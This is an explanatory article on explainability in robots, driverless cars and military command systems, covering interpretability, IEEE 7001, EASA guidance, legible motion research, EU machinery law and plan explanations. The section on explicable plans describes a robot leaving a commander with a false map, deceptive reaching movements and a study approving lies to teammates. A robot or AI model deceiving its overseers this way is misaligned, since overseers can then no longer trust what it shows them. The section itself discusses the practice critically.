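# Explainability of robots, autonomous vehicles and military command systems

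## What there is to explain in a machine that acts

Explainability is the ability of a robot or other autonomous system, or of the people who build and run it, to give someone a usable account of why the system acted as it did. Much of the research on explainability concerns software that classifies or predicts, such as a program that scores loan applicants. There is more to explain about a robot, a driverless car or a military command system, because its output is an action in the world, produced by many components in sequence: sensors, modules written by engineers, modules that learned from data, motors and brakes, and usually a person who supervises or can intervene.

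*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of robots that explain themselves, borrows the philosopher David Lewis's definition of explaining an event as providing "information about its causal history". When a self-driving car brakes, that history involves half a dozen modules and lasts about a second, and a listener rarely wants all of it.

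### A car stops beside a traffic cone

Engineers call the chain of modules that turns sensor data into movement the autonomy stack. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, divide a car's stack into perception, localisation, planning and control. Perception finds the road surface and the objects on it using cameras, radar, ultrasound and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Localisation works out the car's position, mostly by satellite navigation. Planning covers the route and the car's behaviour towards other road users, and many designs put a separate prediction module before the planner to forecast where those road users will go. Control carries out the plan by comparing the intended speed and path with the measured ones and correcting steering, throttle and brakes many times a second. A runtime monitor, a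 simple checked component, often runs beside the chain and overrides the other modules when the car is about to cross a safety limit.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a city street at 30 km/h. A traffic cone stands at the right-hand edge of its lane, next to a parked van. A human driver would squeeze past, but the car stops four metres short of the cone, and the passenger asks why.

The perception module may have classed the cone as a pedestrian, perhaps because its reflective band looks like the one on a safety vest. Or it may have classed the cone correctly, but the position estimate was off by a metre and put the cone in the middle of the lane on the car's map. The car may also have located everything correctly, including a worker behind the van, and the prediction module gave a substantial probability that he would step out. Even with accurate perception and prediction, the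 planner could have had only one path with the required clearance, and that path crossed a solid centre line, which its rules forbid. The planner may instead have set a speed of 5 km/h past the cone, but the brake was stronger than the controller's model assumed, and the controller brought the car to a halt. Or the car may have been on a good path round the cone when the runtime monitor, which uses only the radar, computed a time to collision below its limit and applied the brakes. A remote operator may also have stopped the car by pressing a button.

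These stops look the same to a passenger, but one needs new training images and another needs a different cost setting or a new brake valve. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, therefore sorts research on driving explanations by the operation being explained, and adds system management to the four stages above.

### Interpretability, and why one readable network does not explain the stop

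In machine learning, interpretability is a property of a model: the degree to which a person can understand how it produces its output. This definition is loose. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that the word had no formal technical meaning and that researchers used it for several distinct ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept "ill-defined" and sorts models by the three kinds of transparency that Lipton distinguished.

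A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. Lipton noted that for some models, a person can easily check a single prediction without understanding the whole model. A decision tree, for example, may have thousands of nodes while any one prediction passes through only ten of them.

A model is decomposable if a person can put into words what each input, parameter and calculation means. One node of a decision tree, for instance, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against taking such readings at face value. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and immune deficiency.

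Lipton's notion of algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but in 2016 nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the same term to mean an open mathematical path from input to output, so the vocabulary remains unsettled.

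Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. This bears on machines whose planners engineers wrote by hand. In a car, a controller with three tuned constants is easy to simulate. A planner that scores a thousand candidate paths on twenty cost terms may be decomposable, since each term has a plain meaning, and still be far too complex for anyone to work through.

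Lipton restricted the analysis to supervised learning, where a model maps an input to a prediction, and for robots pointed readers to work by Dragan and colleagues on how people read a robot's actions (legibility, the degree to which a movement lets an observer infer its goal early). The restriction matters, because an act has causes that no single model contains. Imagine that the car's engineers understand the perception network completely and can show which features of the image led it to output a probability of 0.02 that the cone is a person. The planner then applies a rule. It drives on if

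p × H < W,

where p is that probability, H the cost that engineers have assigned to hitting a person and W the cost of waiting. With H at 1,000 and W at 10, the left side is 20 and the car stops. With W at 25 the car drives on, with the same network, the same image and the same 0.02. A complete account of the 0.02 leaves the stop unexplained. Part of the explanation is that somebody set H and W, possibly years earlier and for reasons to do with passenger comfort.

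The braking is also harder to explain because it takes place over many rounds of computation. A stack that runs ten times a second goes through about thirty rounds while the car slows down, and in each one the car's own motion changes what the camera sees next. The network may also have played no part in the braking. If the monitor braked on radar data alone, even a perfect explanation of the network's output would not tell the engineers why the car slowed down.

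Lipton recounts a similar medical case. A model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The association was real, and it arose because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Someone inspecting the model could have spotted the odd association, but would have had to ask the hospital what caused it.

To find out which component made the difference, one has to change something and see what happens. Marfil and colleagues explain this with Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The lowest rung is association, P(y | x), such as how often the car stops in the driving logs when there is a cone. The middle rung is intervention, P(y | do(x)), such as whether the car still stops if somebody takes the cone away. The top rung is the counterfactual, such as whether a car that stopped after classing the cone as a person would have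 stopped had it classed the cone correctly. The passenger's "why" is usually a counterfactual question. Logs alone are enough only for questions of association. Interventions need a test track or a simulator, and counterfactuals need a rerun of that particular moment with one value changed.

A stack with separate modules helps here, because an engineer can replace one module's output and leave the rest alone. An end-to-end system, in which a single learned policy covers most or all of the way from camera to steering, has few places to do this. The engineer can still edit the cone out of the image or change the network's internal values, but what those values represent is a research question. The brakes, the monitor and the remote operator are still outside the network.

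### Five words that come apart

Writers on autonomous systems often do not distinguish between related terms. Atakishiyev and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, and Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, found no single definition of transparency in the literature. The differences are easier to see when a machine has one of these properties but lacks the rest.

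In its plainest sense, transparency is the disclosure of how a system works. A company could publish its source code and all fifty million weights of its driving network, and still nobody could follow the computation or predict the car's next stop. If the car had no recorder, nobody could reconstruct its last stop either. Winfield and colleagues ask whether a system counts as transparent when people can inspect every part and still not understand the resulting behaviour. Their definition requires information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder", which suggests that such a system is not transparent.

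A system can be interpretable without having the other properties. A car might follow a one-line rule, "brake if the radar distance falls below five metres", which anybody who saw it would understand at once. But the maker keeps the rule secret, and the car keeps no log. If a cone is almost exactly five metres away and the radar is noisy, even the engineer who wrote the rule cannot tell whether the car will brake.

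An explanation answers a particular person's question. A screen that shows "Stopping for pedestrian" gives the passenger an explanation, but the system behind it remains closed, opaque and unrecorded, and the passenger is no better at predicting what the car will do at the next traffic cone. The message may also be false, because an explanation can answer the question without being faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the decision. Lipton pointed out that people similarly explain their actions readily, though their explanations reveal little about how their brains work.

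People who live near a machine tend to learn to predict it before they can explain it. If a delivery robot has stopped at every orange object for a year, shopkeepers on its route know that it will stop at an orange cone. They don't know why it stops, and its maker may not know either.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how a past decision came about. A sealed recorder that stores what passed between the modules would let an investigator establish, a month later, that the stop command came from the runtime monitor. Nobody gets an explanation until someone opens the recorder, and recording the outputs of the learned modules does not make those modules easier to understand.

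### Who asks, and when

People want an explanation of the stop at different times, and the timing strongly affects what kind of explanation is useful to them.

| When | Who asks | A typical question about the cone | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the act | Bystander, other driver | Is it going to stop or pull round? | The movement itself, lights, sounds |
| Before deployment | Engineer, certifier | Under what conditions does it stop needlessly, or fail to stop? | Tests, source code, analysis of the models |
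| During the act | Passenger, driver, operator | Why have we stopped, and must I do something? | A short message within seconds |
| After the act | Investigator | Which component gave the command, and on what input? | Time-stamped records |
| After the act | Court | Who could have prevented this, and did they take due care? | The investigator's findings, the company's own files |
| After the act | Commander, military reviewer | Did the machine and its operators stay within what I authorised? | Records, orders, the operator's account |

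The explanation a car's occupant needs depends on the level of automation. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the scale set by SAE International, an engineering society. On this scale, a Level 2 car assists with steering and speed, and a Level 4 car does all the driving within a geofenced area, a zone of ordinary streets whose boundary exists only on a digital map. A Level 2 driver needs an explanation in time to act on it, while a Level 4 passenger can mostly only wait and may want reassurance more than detail.

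Military command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. An operator using a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks options, needs to know the reasons for a proposal in time to reject it. The commander and reviewers need those reasons afterwards to judge whether the decision was justified.

Marfil and colleagues, following Sakai and Nagai, list the questions people ask a robot as what it is going to do, how, and why. "Why" is the hardest to answer because a good answer depends on what the person wants to know. A passenger who is late and an engineer who suspects a radar fault can ask it in the same words and need different answers.

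### IEEE 7001 and the European aviation regulator

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, based a technical standard on these differences. Winfield and colleagues described the draft, P7001, in 2021. IEEE accepted the final text that December and published it the following March as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Winfield, Watson and colleagues (IEEE 7001-2021 for short). The draft names five groups to whom a system should be transparent: users, the wider public including bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It does not list commanders separately, so a commander would have to count as a user or, after the event, as a kind of investigator.

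Each group has its own scale from 0 (none) to 5. An assessor checks whether a system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. In the draft's abbreviated wording for robots, Level 3 for end users is a "why did you just do that?" function. Level 4 adds a "what would you do if … ?" function, which would let the passenger ask about the next cone before the car reaches it. For investigators, Level 4 requires the logging system to "log the reasons for the robot's high level decisions".

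The investigators' scale fits the stopped car closely. Level 2 requires a time-stamped record of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. An investigator could see from this record that the brakes came on, but might be unable to tell whether the planner or the monitor was responsible. Level 3 adds the high-level decisions, and Level 4 adds the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues note that Level 4 is hard to reach because the reasons are inside the control system, and its ordinary software interface does not normally give access to them.

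Companies can use these levels to grade a finished machine or to set targets in its specification beforehand. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) also describes both uses. In one of the draft's worked examples, a fictional maker of hospital cleaning robots sets a target of Level 3 for investigators and goes no higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, a car with learned modules on a public street should have a higher target.

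A claim of compliance alone means little, because a system complies with the draft if it reaches Level 1 for a single group, and Level 1 for users is a manual. Winfield and colleagues call such a claim misleading and want makers to publish the level for each group. Checking that a system has a function also cannot establish that the function's answers are true. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, but the drafting group disagreed about how far a machine should interpret its own logs, because interpretation can introduce errors that a plain record would not contain.

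EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, draws a simpler distinction between two kinds of explainability in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024). It defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and with suitable timing. "Development & post-ops" explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. "Operational" explainability serves flight crews and air traffic controllers, who want information that helps them understand and anticipate the system while they work with it. The agency places the first under assurance, with the evidence that training has produced a sound model, and the second under human factors, with interface design.

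EASA groups the investigator with the engineer because both need in-depth explanations, although they ask for them years apart. IEEE separates them because the investigator needs a data recorder and the engineer needs design documents or source code. IEEE also gives courts their own scale. EASA wants recorded data for three purposes: to monitor safe use in operation, to let the company seeking approval keep assessing the system's safety, and to investigate accidents and incidents. It covers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents and not to establish who was responsible, and it excludes judicial inquiries. Anyone who applied the EASA scheme to road vehicles or military command would have to add courts.

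EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements the proposal covers. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says that users, organisations and authorities need such information, and that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. Its newest text, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, is open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). It covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and extends the agency's guidance beyond machine learning to symbolic AI, the family to which many hand-written planners belong. It also explores advanced automation, in which the human user may be at a remote station or absent altogether. If nobody is on board, the explanation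 meant for the crew has to go to a remote supervisor, and if there is no supervisor, only engineers and investigators remain to ask for one.

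## Movements that show a robot's purpose

People who work or walk near a robot mainly need to know what it will do next, and they rarely have time to ask. Someone sorting parts beside a robot arm has perhaps a second to judge which part the arm is reaching for. Because the worker is looking at the parts, a screen showing the arm's target would be easy to miss.

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) mentions other signals that engineers have tried, including head-mounted displays, paths projected on the ground and lights that convey direction. It also notes that research on the posture of four-legged robots has measured how people feel near the robot, but not whether they can predict its next move, such as a left turn. Since a robot has to move anyway, other researchers try to make the movement itself informative.

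### Legible and predictable movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

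Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare robot motion to handwriting in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. People make some effort to write legibly for others, but fall back on habit in a diary. Their friends would expect the diary to be untidy and might still struggle to read it.

If the scene leaves only one plausible goal, a predictable movement is also legible. Predictability and legibility conflict when two objects stand close together. A hand that reaches straight for the object on the right moves predictably, but for most of the way it could almost as well be reaching for the one on the left. If the hand swings out to the right first, its path is slightly odd but shows early which object it is reaching for.

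### Calculating what an observer believes

To plan such a movement, a robot needs a model of how people guess its purpose. Dragan and Srinivasa start from the finding in psychology that people, including infants, expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. They represent the observer's idea of efficiency as a cost function C, which could be the length of the path. The path with the lowest C is the most predictable, and the probability the observer assigns to a path falls exponentially as C increases.

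Bayes' rule turns this round, from the probability of a movement given a goal to the probability of a goal given the movement so far. Strictly, the calculation needs a sum over every path the robot might still take. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum using only the cheapest remaining path, which gives

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

Here S is the start, Q is the hand's present position, C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to the goal G. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G before the movement began, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path already taken with the cost of going there directly from S, and the smaller the extra cost, the more strongly the observer believes that G is the goal.

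Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for the right-hand of two bottles, which stand at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). An observer expects the robot to prefer shorter paths and has no prior reason to favour either bottle. The bottles are equally far from the start, and the path so far is the same for either goal, so only the remaining distances affect the observer's belief about which bottle is the goal. Halfway along a straight path, at (0.5, 2), the right-hand bottle is 2.06 away and the left-hand one 2.50. The observer's belief that the right-hand bottle is the goal is then exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)), or about 0.61. If the hand goes through (1.2, 2) instead, the distances are 2.01 and 2.97, and the belief rises to about 0.72. This lengthens the whole path by about 5%, from 4.12 to 4.34.

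An early hint is more useful than a late one. The legibility score therefore averages the belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement, with a weight f(t) that shrinks as time passes:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. With that weight and equal time for each half of the path, the straight reach scores about 0.58 and the bent one about 0.63.

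The planner starts from the most predictable path and changes it little by little to raise the score. Nobody programmed in the outward swing; it results from the optimisation. Animators call it exaggeration and count it among their basic principles. The closer together the objects are, the larger the swing. For the middle one of three objects in a row, the straight path is already the most legible, since a swing either way would suggest a neighbour. A drawback is that the planner may take the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps to tell the goals apart.

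Without a limit, the planner can exaggerate a movement far too much. In the example with the bottles, a path through (5, 2) would raise the halfway belief to 0.86 but would be 2.4 times as long as the straight one. A person who saw the hand move past both bottles might well conclude that the robot had broken down. The model can't account for that conclusion because its list of goals contains only the two bottles. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the planner raise legibility only while the path's cost, C, stays at or below a limit β. They call the permitted set of paths a trust region.

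### Testing the model on people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed them videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. They cropped out the human's head so that the eyes would not reveal the target. For each of the three, one path scored higher for predictability and another scored higher for legibility.

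Some participants knew the robot's goal, drew the path they expected and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the path in the video matched it. They rated predictable paths 0.8 points higher on average than legible ones. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored no points for a wrong answer and more points for a right answer the earlier they gave it. They averaged 6.75 points for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation between answers.

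HERB was an exception, because people found its legible path at least as predictable as its straight one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people, none with a technical background, how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it moved straight. Another expected the arm to move one joint at a time, and a third expected a grasp from above. No single cost function fits all these expectations, which is a serious problem for a method that depends on knowing C. The predictability result for the human is also less certain than it looks, because the printed p-value is 0.28, though that may be a misprint for 0.028.

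A further experiment tested the trust region. Each of 297 people saw one of seven paths for the dot, from the straight one to a very wide swing with β = 320. The path accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores, much more than in the earlier experiment. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to fall. They suspected that the measure was at fault, because most viewers of the wide swings had stopped the video near the beginning. They therefore showed 90 more people only the first half of a path and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Confidence was higher at β = 40 than for the straight path or the widest swing. Viewers of the widest swing also thought it more likely that the robot was going for neither object.

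All these participants watched slowed-down videos and had no other task. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) studied a task that people and a robot did together, and found signs of better performance and more trust and comfort when the robot's movements were predictable or legible. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies legibility to plans made of separate steps, and reports a user study in which people preferred legible movements to predictable ones and to ones that only avoided obstacles.

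*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) measured how readable movement affects effort and time. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm while the robot infers which object the person wants and helps with the reach. When the arm's movement showed which object the robot had inferred, people put in 27% less effort, because they could hand over control as soon as they saw that the inference was right. A simulation had suggested a 47% reduction. The task took longer, averaging 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm sometimes moved away from the direct path at first.

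Learned policies can also produce legible movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same legibility score, with its original definitions, to diffusion models, networks that generate a movement by removing noise from a random one in many steps. The choice of method makes no difference to the person beside the robot, but it affects how an engineer can explain the movement. With the classical planner, the engineer can explain why the hand swung to the right by pointing to C, the list of goals and β, whereas in a learned policy much of the answer is in the trained weights. Some settings remain visible, such as the guidance weights in a system called Legibility Diffuser. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises that earlier system because engineers had to tune these weights by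 hand and because it took no account of how ambiguous the scene was.

### Passing a robot in a corridor

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor cares less about where it is going than about which side to pass it on. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared movements that show the robot's destination with movements that show the passing side. In a hallway built in a laboratory, 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, 45 people walked back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end while a robot came towards them at up to 0.33 m/s.

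Each person encountered the robot running five versions of its control software. For each encounter, Goyal and colleagues calculated how long before the closest approach the person and the robot were on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 m apart. They also calculated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

| What the robot's movement showed | Clear passage settled before the closest point | Robot's share of the avoiding |
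|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 1.63 s | 0.23 |
| Passing side, fixed at random beforehand | 1.22 s | 0.18 |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the pedestrian's predicted path | 1.16 s | 0.19 |
| No deliberate signal | 0.28 s | 0.14 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 0.09 |

The destination version did worst. The two possible destinations were at opposite ends of the corridor, so an ordinary efficient path was already as legible as it could be, and everybody knew where the robot was heading. The result therefore does not contradict the reaching experiments, but it does show that a designer has to decide which fact about the robot people need before making that fact legible.

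It is harder to rule out that people benefited just because the robot got out of their way. The version that chose a side at random is some evidence against this, because it ignored the pedestrian's preference and still settled the pass almost a second earlier than the version with no signal. But it also did more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues added these two measures after their questionnaire had found no difference in how quickly and accurately people thought they could tell where the robot was going. That question may have been poorly suited to a corridor where the answer was obvious. On other questions, people rated the two adaptive versions as more competent than the rest.

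In a second study, 45 new participants walked the same corridor while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. With the two adaptive versions, the pass was settled 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds with no signal. This time, people's ratings of the robot did not differ between versions. Readable movement may therefore help people who hardly notice it, and a user survey could miss the benefit. The participants in the first study were mostly young people from a university who met one slow robot at a time, so results might differ in a crowded station.

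### Explicable plans, and movements that mislead

In longer tasks, people judge a robot by its whole plan, such as its route or the order of its steps, using a mental model of how the machine works and what it faces. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, call a plan explicable if the robot can carry it out and its cost in the observer's mental model is close to that of the best plan the observer can think of. Explicability resembles predictability in that the observer knows the goal, but the planner must use both its own model and an estimate of the observer's.

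Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside, whose map predates the disaster. Suppose a wall has collapsed and opened a 20-metre short cut, but the only route on the commander's map is a 35-metre corridor. If the robot heads for the short cut, the commander will think it is driving at a wall. The explicable plan, which matches what the commander expects, is to take the corridor, although it is 15 metres longer. Alternatively, the robot can take the short cut and report that the wall is down, which corrects the commander's model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation.

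To choose between them, the planner minimises

|E| + α × (extra cost of the plan),

where |E| is the number of corrections the commander has to absorb, and α sets how much wasted effort counts against them. With α = 0.05, the corridor costs 0.75 and the short cut with its one correction costs 1, so the robot takes the corridor. With α = 0.1 the corridor costs 1.5, and the robot takes the short cut and explains.

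The formula leaves out a drawback of the silent corridor route. The planner chose the route to fit the commander's false belief, so the robot's behaviour confirms that belief, although nobody has lied. The commander sees nothing odd, asks nothing and keeps using a wrong map, perhaps to send in a rescue team.

A small change to the same mathematics can produce deliberately deceptive movements. In the example with the bottles, a hand bound for the right-hand bottle could pass through (−0.5, 2). At that point, the observer would give the left-hand bottle a probability of 0.61. The path would be about 11% longer than the straight one. Dragan's thesis extends the legibility model to deception, and Chakraborti and colleagues cite work that inverts explicability to hide a robot's intentions. Chakraborti and colleagues also report a study in which participants were generally positive about lying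 to a teammate for the greater good, especially if the teammate would not find out.

The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to explanations in words. People can detect a deceptive reach within seconds, when the hand closes on the other bottle, but they may never detect a false message on a screen. An honestly legible movement reveals the goal the planner is pursuing, but it does not show how the planner came to have that goal. If the perception module has mistaken bleach for water, a legible arm will reach clearly for the bleach, which at least gives somebody time to stop it.

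### What European machinery law will require

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will require some autonomous machines sold in the EU to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". The same provision, section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, also requires manufacturers to adapt these machines to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or through gestures, facial expressions or body movement. A legible path might show operators what a machine is going to do, but it could hardly show them why.

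The duty applies only "where relevant", and only to machines that manufacturers design to work more or less autonomously and whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving". The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning at work would seem to qualify, but lawyers could dispute whether one does if the manufacturer froze its network before sale. A robot with a classical planner that follows fixed rules appears to fall outside the duty, even though its movements may puzzle people just as much.

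"Operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, but not a visitor who walks past. The duty is also one of a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Like most of the requirements in Annex III, it applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, and if the state of the art does not allow full compliance, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

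Section 1.2.1 also requires that machines of the same self-evolving kind be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for one year after collection and may be used only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. A separate log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload.

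The regulation excludes weapons, machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, and road vehicles that have separate Union approval rules. It therefore covers robots in factories and warehouses, but not driverless cars or military command systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed how the Machinery Regulation fits with the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to AI safety components in products under Section A, but have to come through the product law for those under Section B. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The European Commission now has until 2 August 2028 to write the relevant requirements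 into the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers the regulation gives it.

EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the reasons for the move in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A manufacturer whose robot used an AI vision system to detect people could have faced two sets of rules and two conformity assessments for overlapping parts of the same machine. Legislators wanted to avoid duplication and conflicting interpretations, and to suit the rules to machinery. They said they meant to reorganise the obligations and keep their substance. Until the delegated act arrives, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated act contains.

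Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation opposes the move. It argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that rules on matters such as data governance and quality management no longer apply directly to machinery. Standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. The confederation also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" would take systems such as AI-assisted braking out of the high-risk category.

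In its example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague of the driver stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. From January 2027, section 1.2.1 will require such a record if the braking system counts as self-evolving, so the missing record is a weaker argument against the Omnibus than it first appears. But the section doesn't give the driver or a safety representative any right to see the record.

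## Explaining a plan made from a written model

A robot's movement can show what it is about to do, but explaining why requires knowing how the robot chose. This is easiest when the robot chose by searching a model, written by engineers, that lists the actions it can take, what each one requires and what each one changes. Researchers have developed two main ways to explain such plans. One is to turn a person's question into a new constraint and plan again. The other is to correct the person's mistaken beliefs about the robot or its surroundings.

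### States, actions and goals

Classical planning describes the world as a set of facts that are either true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1". A state is the full list of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has a cost, preconditions (facts that must be true before the robot can perform it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given initial state to a goal. An optimal planner finds the sequence with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually write the model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

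*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To take a block to another room, it picks up the block, tucks, moves and puts the block down. In the model, a tucked arm and a low torso are preconditions of "move" and effects of "tuck".

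The planner starts from the initial state, tries the actions whose preconditions hold, works out the resulting states, and repeats this until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. Even 20 facts allow about a million states (2²⁰), so most planners use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to explore first.

A plan made from a written model contains some of its own explanation, in the form of causal links between actions. Two actions are linked if the earlier one makes a fact true, the later one needs that fact, and nothing in between makes it false. Fetch tucks its arm because "move" needs a tucked arm, and it moves because the goal is to have the block in the other room. Anyone with the model and the plan can compute these links without seeing the planner's code. Sreedharan and colleagues also prove that every action in an optimal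 plan supplies at least one causal link. If an action supplied none, the planner could delete it and get a better plan, provided that every action carries a penalty.

A causal link shows what a step is for, but not why the planner chose it over another step that would have done the same job. If Fetch could also drive safely with its arm folded behind it, the link from "tuck" to "move" would be the same, and it wouldn't explain to a person who expected the other posture why the robot tucked its arm.

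### "Why not recharge at waypoint 4?"

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this and not that?", and researchers call the "that" the foil. For example, a reporter supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter was presumably asking why he robbed anything at all.

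*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen participants watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, a parcel was delivered and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why" and 151 were contrastive questions about the plan. Half of the 151 were about why a step was in the plan at all, 35 named an action the participant had expected instead, and only 24 were about timing or order.

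These figures probably overstate how often people ask contrastive questions. Krarup and colleagues counted "why did the robot do A?" as contrastive because they took it to mean "why did the robot do A rather than not do A?", and nearly any why-question can be read that way. The participants also had a full description of each problem and could see everything that happened. Krarup and colleagues cite another study, in which people assessed a program that played the computer game StarCraft. Over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly about things the players could not see.

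The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates their method of answering, model restriction. An inspection robot has to photograph a gauge at waypoint 5. The corridor runs through waypoints 1, 2, 3 and 5, and waypoint 4 is in a side room off waypoint 3. Each leg takes 3 minutes and uses 10% of the battery. The robot starts at waypoint 1 with 40%, and taking and sending the photograph uses 15%, so it has to recharge. The charger at waypoint 2 takes 10 minutes, and the one at waypoint 4 takes 6. The planner chooses waypoint 2, and a technician who knows about the faster charger asks, "Why not recharge at waypoint 4?"

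The program first turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must include a recharge at waypoint 4. It then writes this constraint into a copy of the model by adding a new fact, "has recharged at waypoint 4", which is false at the start. Recharging there makes the fact true, and the program adds the fact to the goal. Any plan that solves the new problem also solves the old one and includes the recharge the technician asked about. The planner solves the new problem as it would any other, and the program sets the two plans side by side.

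| | Planner's own plan | Plan with a recharge at waypoint 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 9 min (3 legs) | 15 min (5 legs) |
| Recharging | 10 min | 6 min |
| Photograph | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 20 min | 22 min |

The technician was right that the charger at waypoint 4 is faster, but the detour adds 6 minutes and the charger saves only 4. She can ask more questions, each of which adds a constraint to the original model or to one of the restricted models. If she knows that a colleague has booked the charger at waypoint 2, she can forbid its use and accept the 22-minute plan. This lets her use information the planner never had, without having to edit the model herself.

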